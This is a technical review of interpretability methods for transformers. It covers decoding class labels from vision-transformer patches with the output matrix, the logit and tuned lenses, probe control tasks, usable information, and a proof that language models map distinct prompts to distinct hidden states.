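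In every model, the average score rose from block to block for both the patches and the class token. Scores varied more among patches than among class tokens, so the class emerges earlier or more clearly in some parts of an image than in others. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the same method to the class token alone and records the first layer at which the correct class ranks first.

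The high rates in the last block are surprising because training does not optimise for them. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, explain that most classifiers apply the output matrix only to the class token after the last block. The final hidden states of the patches have no effect on the prediction, so training never corrects them. The class may still be recoverable from these states because each block applies the same weights to the patches and the class token, so weights that move the class token towards the right prototype tend to move the patches there too. However, *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) compared the two kinds of token at several points inside the model and found that the normalisation step before attention reduces their similarity almost to zero.

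### Patches need one another, but not the class token

Vilas and colleagues blocked parts of the attention in ViT-B/32 to find out how a patch comes to identify the class. Setting every attention weight between different patches to zero reduced the class identifiability rate from 60.73% to about chance (0.12%). Removing attention between the patches and the class token left the rate unchanged.

The second result indicates that patches get class information from other patches, and it rules out the simpler explanation for the high rates, that this information is computed in the class token and then copied to the patches. This agrees with earlier work by Zhai and colleagues, who trained vision transformers without a class token and obtained similar accuracy.

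The first result is harder to interpret because the model never trained with its attention cut off. The researchers conclude that patches can't develop a recognisable class in isolation, and a 32-pixel square of fur or sky is often not enough to identify what the picture shows. But some of the collapse may come from unusual hidden states that later layers can't process properly, even where the patch itself contains enough information. The experiment shows that this network needs attention between patches to build the class, but doesn't measure how well a network trained to classify single patches could do so.

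The object outlines in ImageNet-S separate patches that show the object from those that show the background. Object patches identified the class earlier and more often. After the last block of ViT-B/32, 71.91% of object patches identified it, compared with 56.24% of background patches. If these two groups cover all patches, the overall rate of 60.73% implies that about 29% of patches show the object. Roughly two-thirds of the patches that identify the class would then be background patches, so a high class identifiability score is a poor guide to where the object is in the image.

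Background patches could pick up the class from object patches through attention, or the background itself could suggest it, as a savannah suggests a zebra. Vilas and colleagues tested this by deleting one group of patches from the input after the model had added the position embeddings:

| Patches measured | Rate with the full image | Rate after deleting the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
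| Background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

The class is recovered a good deal less often from both object and background patches, but still far more often than the chance level of 0.1%. The researchers conclude that object patches benefit from context and that the model's class prototypes include typical surroundings. The larger drop for object patches doesn't show that they depend more on the other group, because deleting the background removes far more of the image than deleting the object does.

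The 38.68% for background patches may also overstate how much the surroundings reveal about the class. The remaining patches keep their position embeddings, so the model can detect where the deleted object was and its rough shape. Patches this large also rarely follow the object's outline exactly, so some "background" patches may contain an ear or a paw. Filling the gap with background from another picture would help separate these explanations.

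### When at least one patch is right

In ViT-B/32, 95.58% of images had at least one patch that ranked the correct class first, although the model classified only 81.71% of the images correctly. Vilas and colleagues infer that even misclassified images retain information about the correct class in some of their patches.

How often would chance produce such a patch? The researchers took their models from timm, a library of image models, and Hugging Face gives an input size of 224 × 224 pixels for timm's ViT-B/32. With 32-pixel patches this makes 7 × 7 = 49 patches. If each one picked a class at random, independently of the others, the probability of at least one correct pick would be

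1 − (1 − 1/1,000)⁴⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

A version with 384-pixel images would have 144 patches and a chance level of 13.4%. With 16-pixel patches on 224-pixel images, there are 196 patches and the chance level is 17.8%. None of these chance levels is close to the observed percentages.

The inference about misclassified images is also valid. Even if all the correctly classified images, which make up 81.71% of the total, contain a patch that ranks the right class first, at least 13.87% of all images must be misclassified and still contain such a patch. Since 18.29% of all images are misclassified, at least three-quarters of the misclassified images contain one.

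This doesn't show that the patches contain more information about the class than the classifier's output does, because each image has 49 patch predictions and only one from the classifier, and we need the label to tell which patches are correct. Random picks from 1,000 classes are also too weak a baseline for a trained model, whose mistakes are usually plausible. Suppose each patch only narrowed a dog down to ten similar breeds, and its prediction were a random pick from those ten. If the picks were independent, at least one patch would be correct in 1 − 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 99.4% of images, even though no patch could distinguish the breeds. Real patches influence one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the example shows that approximate information about the class can produce a very high percentage.

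The results for the other models suggest that disagreement among patches contributes to the high percentage of images with at least one correct patch. The GAP model has the highest such percentage and the lowest class identifiability rate. Among the five ImageNet models with 16-pixel patches, this percentage falls almost steadily as the rate rises. Patches that agree with one another are correct more often, but they predict fewer different classes. A fairer baseline would be the percentage of images in which at least one patch ranks a particular wrong class first, such as the classifier's second choice. If that percentage were nearly as high, the 95.58% would mainly reflect the number of guesses.

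### Which parts of the model add the class

Vilas and colleagues also used E to test whether attention or the MLPs bring in the class. For each layer, they counted the tokens for which the layer's output gave the correct class a higher score than its input did. Attention layers did this more often than chance at some stage in every model. MLPs mostly stayed below chance, except for a peak around the second-to-last block. A peak there makes sense because the class token last gathers information from the patches through attention in the final block, so what the final MLP adds to the patches can't affect the answer. In the GAP model, where the patches do determine the answer, the final MLP influenced the hidden states more than any other MLP did.

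To see what the MLPs add, the researchers treated each one as a set of key-value pairs, following earlier work on language models. An MLP computes

MLP(x) = GELU(x W_in) W_out,

where GELU is a smooth function that suppresses negative numbers. Each column of W_in is a key, and its dot product with the hidden state x measures how strongly a certain pattern is present. The matching row of W_out is the value, a vector that the MLP adds in proportion to that strength. Values have the same length as hidden states, so E can translate them into classes. In block 11 of ViT-B/32, one value favours wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman and spider web. Another favours racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball.

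In the deeper blocks, some values matched the class prototypes much more closely than values in a model with random weights did, and the best matches were in MLPs. To check whether the model used these values on actual images, the researchers counted tokens for which one of the five most active keys had a value with the correct class among its top five. In the MLPs of the second-to-last blocks, this happened significantly more often for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, in all models except GAP. Attention layers have similar keys and values, and their contributions to the class were weaker but started earlier and reached more patches.

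E can also help show which patches matter for the answer. At each block, the researchers scored the class token with E and calculated how much its error would fall if it attended slightly more to a given patch. Summing these values over all blocks gives an importance map of the image. With this map, they could delete up to 60% of the patches, least important first, without lowering the accuracy of ViT-B/32. An established method by Chefer and colleagues did slightly better. When the least important patches were deleted first, the area under the accuracy curve (higher is better) was 84.54% for that method and 83.63% for the new one. When the most important were deleted first (lower is better), it was 39.29% for Chefer's method and 41.28% for the new one.

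### Models that give the opposite result

The seven models share much of their design and training, so other vision transformers may behave differently. Schaffer and colleagues applied the output matrix to the patches of 25 classifiers, using PartImageNet++, a dataset with outlined objects. For each image, they averaged the correct class's score over the object patches and separately over the background patches, then counted the images in which the object had the higher average. They call a model aligned if this holds for at least two-thirds of images and inverted if it holds for less than one-third.

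Nineteen classifiers were aligned, including versions of ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and MIIL, with the object patches scoring higher in 97.5% to 98.7% of images. Four were inverted and two were in between. Most of the inverted models classify well. DeiT-S, for instance, has an accuracy of 90.6%, although the object patches scored higher in only 1.4% of images. Two other inverted models were a ViT-B/16 and a ViT-B/32 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours solutions in which small changes to the weights barely affect the error. They have the same architectures as the aligned versions, so the difference must come from training.

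This test compares one class across patches, whereas the class identifiability score compares all classes within one patch. An inverted model could still have a high class identifiability rate, because the correct class can have a low score that is higher than those of the other 999 classes. A high rate seems unlikely for DeiT-S, because the correct class's average score on object patches is −4.73 and these hidden states point partly away from the class prototype.

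Image patches with a low class identifiability score can still contain information about the class. If the correct class came last in every patch, the score would be 1/|C| and the rate 0%, yet the rule "choose the class with the lowest score" would classify every image correctly. Only scores scattered around 0.5 suggest that there is no signal, and even then a different decoder might find one.

Schaffer and colleagues prove that training need not favour either direction. They construct a small transformer with one attention block and show that different weights can make its patches aligned, inverted or uninformative while it classifies optimally, with exactly the same outputs. In a simplified version, each patch stores its evidence s for a class as s/α, and attention multiplies what the class token collects by α. The two factors cancel, so the class token receives s for any α. With α = 1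 the patches contain the evidence directly, with α = −1 they contain it with the opposite sign, and with a very large α they contain almost none of it. The error is the same in all three cases, so minimising it does not favour any of them.

Experiments with small vision transformers on artificial images support this. Each image contained a random object patch on a background of noise. Classifiers tended to become aligned when the background varied much more than the object, and inverted when it varied much less. But the same data and settings could give different results depending on the random starting point.

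Models that learn to match images with captions, such as CLIP, have no fixed list of classes, so the researchers compared each patch with the model's embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". In all 41 models of this type, the background usually matched the phrase better than the object did. The object scored higher in 1.5% to 22.5% of images, depending on the model.

CLIP's patches nevertheless contain plenty of information about the class. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of one CLIP model. In the middle layers, ordinary patches revealed more about the class than the class token did. The class token overtook them only in the final layers.

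### Image patches inside vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often pass CLIP's patch states to a language model as if they were words. The language model's output matrix scores vocabulary tokens, so researchers can use it to read the patches as words. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) adapts the class identifiability score to four vision-language models from the LLaVA family. The target is the name of a body part, such as "tail" for a cat's tail, and the candidates are all the tokens in the vocabulary. The study used 567 images with 2,840 outlined parts.

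With so many candidates, the original score would barely distinguish good ranks from mediocre ones. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 100th place would score 0.997. Takishita and colleagues therefore use logarithms:

r = 1 − log(rank) / log(|V|),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and ranks have to start at 1, since the logarithm of 0 doesn't exist. First place still scores 1, but tenth place now scores 0.78 and 100th place 0.56. For each part they keep the score of its best patch, because earlier work had found that a few patches hold most of the information about an object.

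These changes also move the chance level. For a single patch with a random ranking, the average score is about 1/ln(32,000) ≈ 0.10, not 0.5. Taking the best of ten independent patches raises it to about 0.28, so large parts have an advantage over small ones. The reported scores are far higher, ranging in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model from 0.82 for parts of people to 0.92 for parts of cows. A score of 0.9 corresponds roughly to third place in the vocabulary. In the LLaVA models, a part's size also had little or no relation to its score, so part size can't explain much of the result.

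The researchers repeated the attention test to find out whether the image encoder or the language model puts the part into context. Blocking attention between the part and the rest of the image in both components lowered the scores sharply, though some parts remained identifiable. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference, so CLIP's patch states already contain most of the information needed to identify the part. Yet when the researchers blocked it only in CLIP, the language model made up for much of the loss. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it compensated almost completely for blocking in the last six of CLIP's 24 layers. A component can therefore supply the context even if it normally doesn't need to, and a test that blocks attention in only one component would miss this.

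The score also affects when the answer seems to appear. Takishita and colleagues found fairly high scores for most parts from the first layer of the language model. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), which decodes the patches of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 into words, describes the shallow to middle layers as random guessing and finds that object categories emerge only from the middle layers onwards. However, it looks for whole objects rather than parts. A logarithmic rank for the best patch also gives credit for a word in tenth place, long before that word would appear as the decoded text.

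The most recent of these studies, *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), returns to what the patches reveal when the model answers wrongly. It tests LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. The score is the fraction of competing words that rank below the correct one. For a red traffic light, the competing words are the ten other colours on the study's list. The question comes after the image in these models, so the patches can't contain information from the question's wording.

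A simple classifier combines the scores from all layers and decides whether the patches contain the correct attribute. A second classifier checks whether the model has located the object. Both classifiers gave positive results for 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's. Veikherman and colleagues conclude that these models usually encode the relevant evidence but fail to use it.

Unlike the count of images with at least one correct patch, this study allows for lucky hits. The researchers added noise to the object in each picture and measured how often the classifiers then found nothing. If they miss evidence that is truly absent at least as often as they miss it in the noisy pictures, the share of errors with usable evidence must be at least

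1 − (share with nothing found in the original pictures) / (share with nothing found in the noisy pictures).

This gives lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The assumption could fail, however, because a patch that the model recognises as part of a fire engine may rank "red" highly through association, even if the model hasn't encoded the colour. Noise hides the fire engine as well as its colour, so the noisy pictures wouldn't reveal such false positives.

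An intervention supports this more directly. The researchers increased the attention from the question's words to the object's patches. This corrected 25.2% of the wrong answers for which the classifiers had found the evidence, compared with 12% of those for which they hadn't.

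## Reading the label with the output matrix or with a trained probe

The class identifiability score uses the model's own output matrix to decode the label from hidden states. A researcher can instead train a new classifier on those states and measure its accuracy. Decoding with the output matrix shows whether a state already represents the label in the form the model uses to make predictions. A trained classifier can also detect labels stored in other forms.

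### Applying the output matrix to earlier layers

The practice of reading early hidden states with the output matrix comes from language models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace it to a 2020 blog post by a writer called nostalgebraist, who named it the logit lens ("logits" are the scores that the output matrix produces). Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the final scores are

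scores = norm(h + F) W,

where h is the hidden state after some layer, F is the sum of everything the later layers add, norm is the model's final normalisation and W is the output matrix. The logit lens sets F to zero:

logit lens(h) = norm(h) W.

A softmax turns these scores into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, the predictions approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer, so we can see at what depth the next token becomes readable.

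Leaving out F assumes that all layers share one coordinate system, so a direction that represents a word at the last layer also represents it at the middle layers. Suppose a model has three classes, and its output matrix reads "cat" from the first coordinate, "dog" from the second and "fox" from the third. A middle layer stores cat as (0, 1, 0), dog as (0, 0, 1) and fox as (1, 0, 0), and a later layer reorders the coordinates so that the model always answers correctly. At the middle layer, the logit lens labels every cat as a dog, every dog as a fox and every fox as a cat. Its identifiability rate is 0%, while a linear classifier trained on the same states would reach 100%.

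Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other model families, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the input token rather than a plausible next token, so the output matrix identifies the input better than the label at those layers.

The lens can also favour some tokens over others. To measure this, the researchers averaged its probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the final layer's average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the final-layer averages of the 160-million and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models is only 0.0068 bits.

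### A learned correction for each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues propose as a remedy, adds a trained correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b).

The vector b approximates what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The square matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. In the example with three animals, training would set A to move each number to its proper place.

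The researchers adjust A and b to match the lens's probabilities to the model's final probabilities as closely as possible, and leave the output matrix unchanged. Training uses no correct answers, so it doesn't push the correction to learn information about the task that the model lacks. Training takes 250 steps of 2¹⁸ tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total, and runs in less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

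The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model family tested, and with much less bias. The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. Belrose and colleagues defined an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing, and measured its correlation with how late in training the model settled on its answer. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

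Corrections trained for one layer also work at nearby layers with only a modest loss, so the coordinates change gradually between layers. The loss grows as the statistics of the two layers' hidden states become less similar (in Pythia 12B, the rank correlation between similarity and loss is −0.78).

A trained correction might still pick up information that the model ignores. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested for this by finding the directions that most affect the lens's output, then removing each one from the model's hidden states by replacing its value with the average. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

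*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers, the tuned lens's top prediction is usually a very common token, whereas the logit lens favours rarer ones. The paper checked whether the tuned lens itself caused this and concluded that the common tokens reflect the information in those layers. That is plausible, since the best prediction from a hidden state that contains little about the answer is how often each token occurs.

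The correction helps much less with image patches inside vision-language models. *LatentLens* (2026) tested four combinations of language model and image encoder, and measured the percentage of patches for which each lens gave an interpretable word. The tuned lens was 1.8 percentage points better than the logit lens in one combination and worse in the other three. In one of those three, it was better in early layers but 31 to 44 points worse in layers 24 to 31.

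### What a trained probe can learn by itself

A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b) instead of using the output matrix. A has one row per label, and both A and b are learned from hidden states with known labels. The probe can therefore find label information along any direction in the hidden state, but part of its accuracy may come from memorisation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and uses recurrent networks. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags, and computed their selectivity with a control task in which every word had a fixed random tag:

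| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real task. To predict random tags, however, a probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. The large MLP can do this for nearly every word, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is little evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. A much smaller hidden layer reliably reduced this memorization, but dropout, a popular way to constrain such probes, did not.

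Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one appears to represent the property best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because probes can read the word's identity more easily there.

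*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to success on a control task. Its own probe, which prompts a language model for the answer, reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The objection is reasonable because each word always gets the same random tag. A hidden state that identifies the word therefore also determines the tag, so control accuracy depends on the state as well as on the probe.

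Random tags don't carry over directly to images. They work for text because the same words recur in the test sentences, whereas photographs hardly ever recur. A probe that had memorised a random label for every training image would perform at chance on new images. Above-chance accuracy on new images therefore can't come from this kind of memorisation, so a control has to test for other shortcuts, such as a patch's position.

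Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to account for a state's position in the reasoning. Its probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could succeed from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, so they must have used information beyond position.

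### Information that a given decoder can use

Control tasks test whether a probe is too powerful. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the decoder's power part of the definition of information instead. In their V-information, each decoder in the permitted family V turns a hidden state x into a probability for every label. The remaining uncertainty about the label Y is the lowest average penalty that a decoder in the family can achieve:

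H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f[x](y)].

V-information, also called usable information, is the reduction in this penalty when the decoder receives the state:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the decoder receives nothing. The family must let decoders ignore the state, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

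In the exclusive-or example, the four states are equally likely, and the lowest average log loss for predicting the label without seeing the state is 1 bit. Let V contain the linear classifiers that turn their score into a probability with the logistic function. The best one sets all its weights to zero and gives each label a probability of 50%, so the loss stays at 1 bit and the usable information is zero. A linear rule can get three of the four cases right, but its mistake on the fourth adds more loss than it saves on the others. Appending the product x₁x₂ to the state raises the usable information to 1 bit.

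Computation can therefore create usable information but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

The logit lens uses one fixed decoder per model. The tuned lens keeps the model's output matrix and learns only A and b, while a linear probe can use any matrix. Apart from the normalisation step, every tuned lens is a linear classifier, so the best possible linear probe predicts the label at least as well. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, including its mistakes, whereas a probe is trained on the correct labels and can find the right answer where the model gives a wrong one.

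### Which patches matter to the classifier?

Vilas and colleagues compared the output matrix with linear probes on ViT-B/32. Following Raghu and colleagues, they trained a separate probe for every layer and token position, using ten images per class from ImageNet-S. The model has 12 layers and 50 token positions (49 patches and a class token), so this required 600 probes. In some inner layers, the probes predicted the correct class more often than the output matrix did.

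The researchers then tested whether the probes' scores show which patches matter to the model's decision. They computed each patch's class identifiability score from the probe's ranking of the classes, then removed patches in order of this score, as in the deletion test for their importance map.

The probe scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered, but the importance map that Vilas and colleagues had built with the output matrix did well on the same test. They conclude that a probe can succeed by separating classes along features that the model doesn't use to classify, whereas the output matrix measures how closely a state matches the model's own class prototypes.

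But this comparison changes both the decoder and the criterion for ranking patches. The probe scores rank patches by how readable the class is in them, whereas the importance map ranks them by their estimated influence on the class token's error. To isolate the effect of the decoder, the researchers would also have to rank the patches by their class identifiability under the output matrix.

That ranking might also do badly. Many of the patches that identify the class under the output matrix show background, and deleting one may remove only a piece of sky or grass. Several patches may also contain the same evidence, so deleting one changes little. The experiment shows that a high probe score is a poor guide to importance, but it doesn't show that the output matrix is a better guide when used in the same way.

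Huang and Chang (2025) used a more direct intervention on the same architecture in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then copied the hidden state of one patch from an image with two shapes into the model's run on an image with one shape, and checked whether the prediction changed from one to two.

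In the middle layers, copying the patch of a shape present in both images often changed the prediction to two, even though linear probes recovered the count from such patches only weakly. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate on these patches, but copying them had no effect. Probes recovered the count from the class token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the prediction only in the final layers.

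Patches lose influence in the final layers partly because of the architecture, which leaves the class token few or no chances to read them. The middle-layer class token may also matter more than the copying results suggest, since later attention can overwrite the copied state. If copying a patch changes the answer, the patch must contain some information about the count, even if a linear probe can't extract it. The rest of the network is a much more flexible decoder than the probe. With three or four shapes, though, copying patches often moved the prediction only part of the way to the right count.

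Decodability and influence sometimes occur together. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, two Llama models scored relatively high on both, unlike Qwen3 14B.

### Labels that the output matrix misses

In language models too, a low score under the output matrix doesn't prove that the label is absent. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), Qwen3-8B had to count the animals in a short passage and could answer only with a digit from 1 to 9. It was right 13.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. In the layers listed, linear probes on its hidden states explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in the count.

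The directions that encode the count are nearly perpendicular to the output matrix's rows for the digits, with cosines of at most 0.032 in absolute value. This is close to chance, since two random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. In the last layer, the correct digit had a median rank of about 55,000 among roughly 152,000 tokens. This rank corresponds to a class identifiability score of 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from a random ranking.

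The probe results probably overstate how well the model represents the count. Garcia averaged the hidden states at all mentions of the animal, but the model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt. The probes also explained 97.7% of the variance at layer 0, before the model could have done much counting, so they may have relied on regularities in the prompts.

A better test was to retrain only the nine digit rows of the output matrix, leaving the hidden states unchanged. This raised accuracy on the next digit from 13.7% to 60.7%, so the last position must have held usable information about the count that the original matrix didn't use. But the model still never produced the right answer in free generation. Retraining parts of the attention layers raised accuracy there to 83.1% and brought the correct digit's median rank to 1, so the output matrix was only part of the problem.

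Changes along some directions of the hidden state barely affect the output matrix's scores, so the logit lens can't detect information stored there. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses an earlier definition of a model's "dark space" as the 5% of directions that the matrix amplifies least. The share can be much larger in an image classifier with few classes. The CIFAR100 model has hidden states of 768 numbers and an output matrix with only 100 rows, so at least 668 independent directions have no effect on any class score, though a linear probe can read all of them.

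The output matrix can work for some classes and fail for others, even in the same model. Schaffer and colleagues compared animals with other objects in DINOv2-L/14, a classifier built on a vision transformer pretrained without labels. For objects other than animals, patches showing the object usually had higher scores for its class in the last layer than background patches did. For animals, there was no clear difference in the last layer, and the background usually scored higher one layer earlier.

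A lens that corrects the coordinates may still miss the answer if the correction isn't flexible enough. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a language model perform a task when researchers add them to its hidden states. It reports that these vectors can steer a model even where the logit lens can't find the right answer. To check whether mismatched coordinates explain this, it uses a tuned lens that can rescale and shift each coordinate but can't mix them. This restriction keeps the lens from learning the task itself, but the lens would fail on the model with three animals, because rescaling and shifting can't undo a rotation of all three coordinates. A negative result with such a lens therefore leaves open whether a full matrix would find the answer.

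The full tuned lens has the opposite weakness. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the criticism that it learns correlations with the final output and so tends to skip the intermediate steps. Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A middle layer may represent "France", but a lens trained to match the final output does best if it outputs "Paris" as soon as it can predict that answer.

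The Jacobian lens, a newer alternative, replaces the trained matrix A with a matrix J computed from the model itself. J describes how a small change in the hidden state would change the final hidden state. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves every vector unchanged. In the example with three animals, J moves each number to its proper place, so this lens would identify every animal without training on the model's outputs. But in a real transformer, J varies with the prompt and the position, and it describes only the effect of small changes.

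## The proof that different prompts give different hidden states

When a probe or a lens fails, another decoder may still succeed, unless two inputs with different answers have exactly the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain assumptions, such collisions almost never happen in decoder-only language models. The preprint appeared in October 2025 and a revised version at ICLR 2026.

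The theorem concerns the last token's hidden state after the final layer, which the model uses to predict the next token. Write r(s; θ) for this state, where s is the prompt and θ is the list of all the model's parameters. Suppose that a developer draws the initial parameters from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and then takes any fixed number of gradient descent steps. With probability 1,

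s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts that fit into the model's context window. Parameter settings with collisions do exist, but a random draw has zero probability of hitting one, just as a dart has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line.

Sutter and colleagues had proved a weaker result earlier in 2025. They considered the states at all positions together, and only in models with random, untrained weights. If two prompts differ in their third token, the result guarantees different states at position 3, but the states at the last position could still be the same.

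### Why a collision takes an exact coincidence

The idea behind the proof can be shown with a network that has a single parameter θ and two possible inputs, x = 1 and x = 2. Let the hidden state be SiLU(θx), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is an activation function that many language models use. The two inputs give the same hidden state only if θ = 0 or θ ≈ −0.88, and if θ is drawn from a normal distribution, the probability of drawing either value is zero. With the older activation function ReLU, which computes max(0, z), both inputs give the state 0 for every negative θ, so they share a hidden state in half of all draws.

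SiLU is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series around every point. If an analytic function of one variable is zero on any interval, all the coefficients of its series there are zero, and the function is zero everywhere. ReLU is zero on half the number line and then rises, which an analytic function can't do. Similarly, a real-analytic function of many variables is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve in a plane.

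For two different prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues apply this fact to

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly where the prompts collide. This function is analytic because every part of the transformer is. Embeddings and matrix products are polynomials. The softmax divides exponentials by a positive sum. Normalisation divides by the square root of the variance plus a small constant ε > 0, so the denominator never reaches zero. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic too.

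We still need to show that h is not zero everywhere, and one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different states is enough. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, we can set all the weights inside the layers to zero. Each layer then adds nothing, so the final state is the sum of the last token's word and position embeddings, and we can choose embeddings that make this sum differ between the prompts.

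If the prompts differ at an earlier word, as in "dog bites man" and "cat bites man", one attention head has to carry the difference to the last position. Suppose the head puts 99% of its weight on the first word, and its value is 1 for "dog" and 0 for every other word. Its output at "man" is then 0.99 for the first prompt and 0 for the second, and the remaining layers pass this difference on unchanged.

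The paper's construction differs slightly and misses a case. It gives the last token the same embedding as the first prompt's token at the position where the prompts differ. With the prompts "a b" and "b b", this gives "a" and "b" the same embedding, so both prompts produce the same hidden state. Swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes the proof.

Any given pair of prompts therefore collides with probability zero. GPT-2, with 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible prompts. Because this number is finite, the probabilities for all the pairs add up to zero, so the probability that any two prompts collide is also zero.

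### Why training doesn't create collisions

Gradient descent could in principle undo this result by moving many starting points to the same point. For example, with one parameter θ and the loss θ²/2, the gradient is θ. A step of size 1 moves every starting value to 0, so if two prompts have the same hidden state at θ = 0, training is certain to produce that collision. A step of size 0.1 moves θ to 0.9θ. This narrows the distribution of possible values but leaves it with a density, so any particular value still has probability zero.

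Nikolaou and colleagues show that the steps of a transformer's training are of the harmless kind. They look at the determinant of the step's Jacobian, which measures how much the step stretches or shrinks small volumes of parameter space. The determinant is itself an analytic function of the parameters, so again a single non-zero value is enough. When all parameters are zero, it equals

(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d,

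where η is the step size, d is the length of a hidden state, and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution. Because ‖w‖ is always less than 1, the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. Steps on batches of examples give the same formula with the average target distribution.

The step can therefore flatten volumes only on a set of parameters with measure zero. Everywhere else it is locally reversible, so the parameters still have a density after the step, and after any finite number of steps. The proof doesn't extend to the limit of infinitely many steps. In the one-parameter example, repeated steps of size 0.1 bring every starting value closer and closer to 0.

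### What the assumptions exclude

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Parameters and states are exact real numbers | Actual computer arithmetic, which rounds them |
| Every component is real-analytic | ReLU, and routers that send each token to only a few of several MLPs |
| Every position has its own learned embedding | Rotary position embeddings, as in Llama, Mistral and Gemma 3 |
| The initial parameters have a joint density | Weights set by hand, and parameters that always start at the same value |
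| No two tokens have equal embeddings (this follows from the density) | New tokens that start as copies of the same vector |
| The set of prompts is finite | Continuous inputs, and prompts of unlimited length |
| Training uses gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with step sizes between 0 and 1 | Adam (the usual optimiser for language models), gradient clipping, and other losses |

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 language models, found that all are analytic, and concluded that the theorem applies directly to these models. This doesn't follow for seven of them (Mixtral, Grok-1, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-V3 and two of the Qwen models), which are mixtures of experts. In these models, a router scores several MLPs for each token and uses only the highest-scoring few. The output jumps whenever the ranking changes, so it is not a continuous function of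 the parameters and therefore not analytic. A proof for these models would have to deal separately with each region of parameter space in which the routing stays the same.

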